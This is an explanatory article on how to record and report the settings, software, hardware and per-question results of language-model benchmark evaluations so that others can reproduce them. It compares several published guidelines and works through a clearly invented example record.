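The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and it took comments on the draft until March 31.

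Institutes from nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which refers readers to the draft for more detail on decoding settings and evaluation code. In July, *Best Practice* still cited the January version, so anyone who claims to follow NIST AI 800-2 should state which version they mean.

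NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. The recommendations in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) come from three years of developing lm-evaluation-harness. The table compares these three sets of guidance with the check in *Evaluation Cards*.

| Guidance | Decoding settings | Software versions | Hardware | Repeated runs |
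|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k; report reasoning effort | Model version, code version, provider and known serving details | Not requested | Several runs per question; document the number |
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | "Hyperparameters" in general | Exact command and environment | CPU or GPU type, memory and running time | Error bars, with the source of variation |
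| Biderman and colleagues | All generation settings | Exact evaluation code | Not requested | Variance over several runs |
| *Evaluation Cards* check | Temperature and output limit | Harness, for agents only | Not checked | Not checked |

Of the four, only the NeurIPS checklist covers hardware, but it does not mention decoding settings, the inference engine or the number format. An author could answer its question about hyperparameters with a training learning rate and never state a temperature. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review, but authors may answer "No" to a question if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation that error bars would require. The checklist used by ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for language conferences, is largely adapted from the 2021 NeurIPS version.

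The International Network gives the most specific advice on decoding. It warns that output can vary at temperature 0 because of batching, and that a faulty template or engine can make a model perform worse. To catch such faults, it recommends comparing a small trial run with the developer's published scores. The comparison would reveal a large error, but an evaluator who investigates only disappointing scores will correct the faults that lower results and leave in place those that raise them.

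None of the four explicitly includes the batch limit or distinguishes the settings an engine used from those the evaluator requested. Pape and colleagues' recommendations cover more of the serving software and depend on how much of it the evaluator controls.

| Access to the model | What to report |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted | Engine and version, exact model files, number format, hardware, decoding settings, template handling and relevant optimizations; a container or fixed list of software versions where possible |
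| Managed API | Provider, exact model name, date, every API setting, and any revision or fingerprint the service returns |
| Router | Router and API version, routing policy, the host and model used for each request where available, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

They recommend repeating important tests of managed models and treating the results as specific to the test date. The same applies to a routed model if the evaluator cannot fix both the host and the model revision. For leaderboards, they suggest running each model in both a reference engine and a fast one when possible, and publishing the difference.

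An engine's name and version may also stop being enough if the software disappears. Pape and colleagues counted 121 self-hosted engines, 43 of which had no changes to their main code for six months. Saving a container preserves access to an engine if its project is abandoned.

### Shared formats for results

A common file format makes these details easier to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a format that stores each evaluation as a structured record. The record has fields for who ran the test, the hosted platform or local engine used, the generation settings, the metric and its uncertainty, plus a free-form section for details without a standard field. A companion file can hold every question, output and score. Converters fill in the record from the logs of three common harnesses, including lm-evaluation-harness.

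The format allows incomplete records so that it can include older results, and many fields are empty. The platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of entries. If each of the 31 source formats counts equally, the platform is present in 27% of entries and the temperature in 23%. *Evaluation Cards* takes its run data from the same collection, so the two sets of figures are not independent evidence of poor reporting.

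The companion file can help explain why a repeated test gives different results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, an evaluation framework, and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs used different questions despite having the same HELM recipe, because other software had changed the order of the data. On another, the official outputs for the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new outputs contained text and earned low scores. The average scores would not have shown either cause.

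The format covers multimodal tests only partially. Batzner and colleagues note that it can reveal a discrepancy without showing the cause when serving details are missing.

### A minimum record and an extended one

The minimum record below lets another evaluator test a score and the conclusion drawn from it. The extended record adds what they need to reproduce the exact tokens or work out why two runs differ.

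| Item | Minimum record | Extended record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Benchmark version and question IDs | A hash (short digital fingerprint) of each question |
| Model | Exact name and revision | Hashes of the weight files |
| Software | Engine and harness versions; for hosted models, the provider, host and dates | Container, GPU driver and launch command |
| Number format | Format of the weights and KV cache | Precision of the arithmetic, including whether TF32 is on |
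| Hardware | GPU type and count | How the engine divides the model among GPUs |
| Prompt | One complete rendered prompt; image size limits | Token IDs of every prompt |
| Decoding | Resolved settings, output limit and reasoning effort | The engine's log of settings for each request |
| Batch policy | Batch limit, prefix caching and deterministic mode | Order and time of every request |
| Runs | Number of runs, seeds and type of standard error | Results from a second engine or GPU type |
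| Results | Score for each question in each run; numbers of truncated, refused and failed requests | Complete outputs and grading logs |
| Grader | Rules, or the judge model and its prompt | Agreement with human grades |
| Timing, if reported | Request rate, warm-up, output lengths, starting point of the clock and percentiles | Times for every request |

The decoding row requires resolved settings, meaning the values the engine used after combining the request with its defaults. The Qwen2.5-VL case showed that two very different setups can have the same requested temperature.

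Evaluators should also explain empty fields. A missing temperature could mean that the evaluator forgot to record it, that the provider does not reveal it, or that the model does not accept one. A table can distinguish these cases with the labels "not recorded", "hidden by provider" and "not supported".

Results for each question let readers check how the evaluator calculated an average. In Tang and Zheng's test of tool calls, one small Qwen model made valid calls in 85% of all its turns, but the average was 34% when each of its eight task attempts counted equally. Either average alone would have been misleading. A single attempt with 41 turns of repeated valid calls accounted for most of the 85% figure.

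### A completed record

Suppose a company wants to know whether its fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads scanned invoices more accurately than the original. All the results in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The fine-tuned model (B) is more accurate than the original (A) on invoices of this kind |
| Level claimed | Same score and same conclusion, but not the same tokens |
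| Questions | Invoice test 1.2, 400 questions with one scanned page each; IDs in the results file |
| Models | A: Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, revision saved; B: internal version 14 |
| Software | vLLM 0.18.0 in a saved container; company test script 2.3 |
| Number format | BF16 for weights and KV cache |
| Hardware | One H100 per model |
| Prompt | Template from the original model for both; complete example saved; no date; pages up to 2,240 by 3,360 pixels, or 9,600 image tokens |
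| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1, top-k off, min-p 0, repetition penalty 1, other penalties 0; values from vLLM's log, with the models' generation files off |
| Length | Output limit 256 tokens; context window 16,384 |
| Batch policy | Up to 16 requests at once; prefix caching off; deterministic mode off |
| Runs | Four per model, seeds 1 to 4, alternating between A and B |
| Grader | Exact match after removing spaces and currency signs |
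| Scores | A: 81.0%; B: 85.0% |
| Standard errors, same questions | A: 0.6 points; B: 0.5 points |
| Difference | 4.0 points in B's favor; 95% interval for new questions, 1.1 to 6.9 |
| Problem requests | 3,200 sent; 6 reached the output limit and counted as wrong; 2 timed out and succeeded on a second attempt; none refused |
| Timing | Separate run, one request at a time, 10 warm-up requests, then 400 per model; clock started at the client before upload; natural output length, median 28 tokens for both |
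| Response time | Median time to first token 0.6 seconds and median total time 0.8 seconds for both; 95th percentile of total time 1.1 seconds for both |
| Not tested | Other engines, GPU types and batch limits |

Suppose another team runs the same questions four times per model in Ollama and gets 78.5% for A and 82.9% for B. If its standard errors are the same, A's new score should be within about 1.7 points of the original, but the difference is 2.5 points. B's scores also differ by more than would normally be expected from chance. The team has failed to reproduce the scores, but B leads by 4.4 points, so the conclusion that B scores higher holds.

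The team can also use the record to decide where to start looking for the cause. It can check whether Ollama applied a repetition penalty, shrank the pages or added a token to the prompt. If most of the lost points are on questions about small print, the image limit is the most likely explanation. If the original report had contained only "Qwen2.5-VL, temperature 0.7, 81%", the team could not choose among these causes.

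### Cost, hosted models and imposed settings

Most of the minimum record consists of values the software already has, and a script can save them at launch. This weakens the objection that full disclosure takes too much work. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation evaluators must fill in by hand is not widely used, partly because it duplicates work.

Storage is rarely expensive either. Ten runs of a 500-question test with 10,000 tokens per answer produce about 200 megabytes of text at four characters per token. Repeated runs cost more, but error bars require them whatever the reporting standard. When records are poor, other researchers may have to repeat the work. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the agent tests.

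Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold some details. Complete outputs can reveal secret test questions, which developers could then train on. Invoices can contain personal data. The evaluator can publish scores under anonymous question IDs and give the outputs only to an auditor. Readers can still make paired comparisons, but they cannot check the grading themselves.

The International Network leaves open what evaluators with small budgets should prioritize. A sensible rule is to save first whatever nobody can reconstruct later, which means the prompts, raw outputs, resolved settings and software versions. Evaluators can leave confidence intervals for later, since anyone can calculate them from saved results.

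The evaluator of a hosted model cannot disclose what the provider withholds, but can still record the date, every request and response, and which fields the provider hides. Without the hidden details, the evaluator cannot guarantee that a rerun will produce the same tokens, and a mismatch in scores is hard to explain. Saved responses let others regrade the answers after the provider retires the model. They can then confirm that the score follows from the outputs, but not that the model would produce those outputs again.

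A third objection is that a standard could force every model to use the same configuration, which would favor some models over others. Good evidence supports this objection. Biderman and colleagues tested five older models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. One lists lettered options, and the other scores each possible answer as a continuation of the question.

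| Model | Answer as continuation | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral's lead over GPT-NeoX is 46 points with lettered options and 12 with the other prompt style. GPT-NeoX scored close to chance with lettered options because it failed to follow the format, so that prompt did not measure its knowledge of science. Similarly, the text-only interface used for every model in the tool-call tests lowered Llama 3.2's rate of valid calls.

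This objection applies to rules about which configuration to use, not to rules about disclosing it. The International Network distinguishes between producing answers and grading them. Grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Choosing settings for each model has drawbacks too. If a developer tries 50 prompts for its own model and one for a competitor's, the comparison will probably favor its own model, even if it reports both final prompts accurately. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to tune on questions they do not use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 20% to 30% of the questions reserved for that score. On a 500-question test, this leaves 100 to 150 questions. At 50% accuracy with one answer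 per question, the standard error rises from 2.2 points to between 4.1 and 5.0. This loss of precision matters less when many questions are available.

If the budget allows, the evaluator can report two scores for each model, one under common settings and one under its developer's recommended settings. If the same model leads in both, the choice between these settings does not affect which model comes first. If the order changes, the evaluator should report both results and identify which settings match the intended use.
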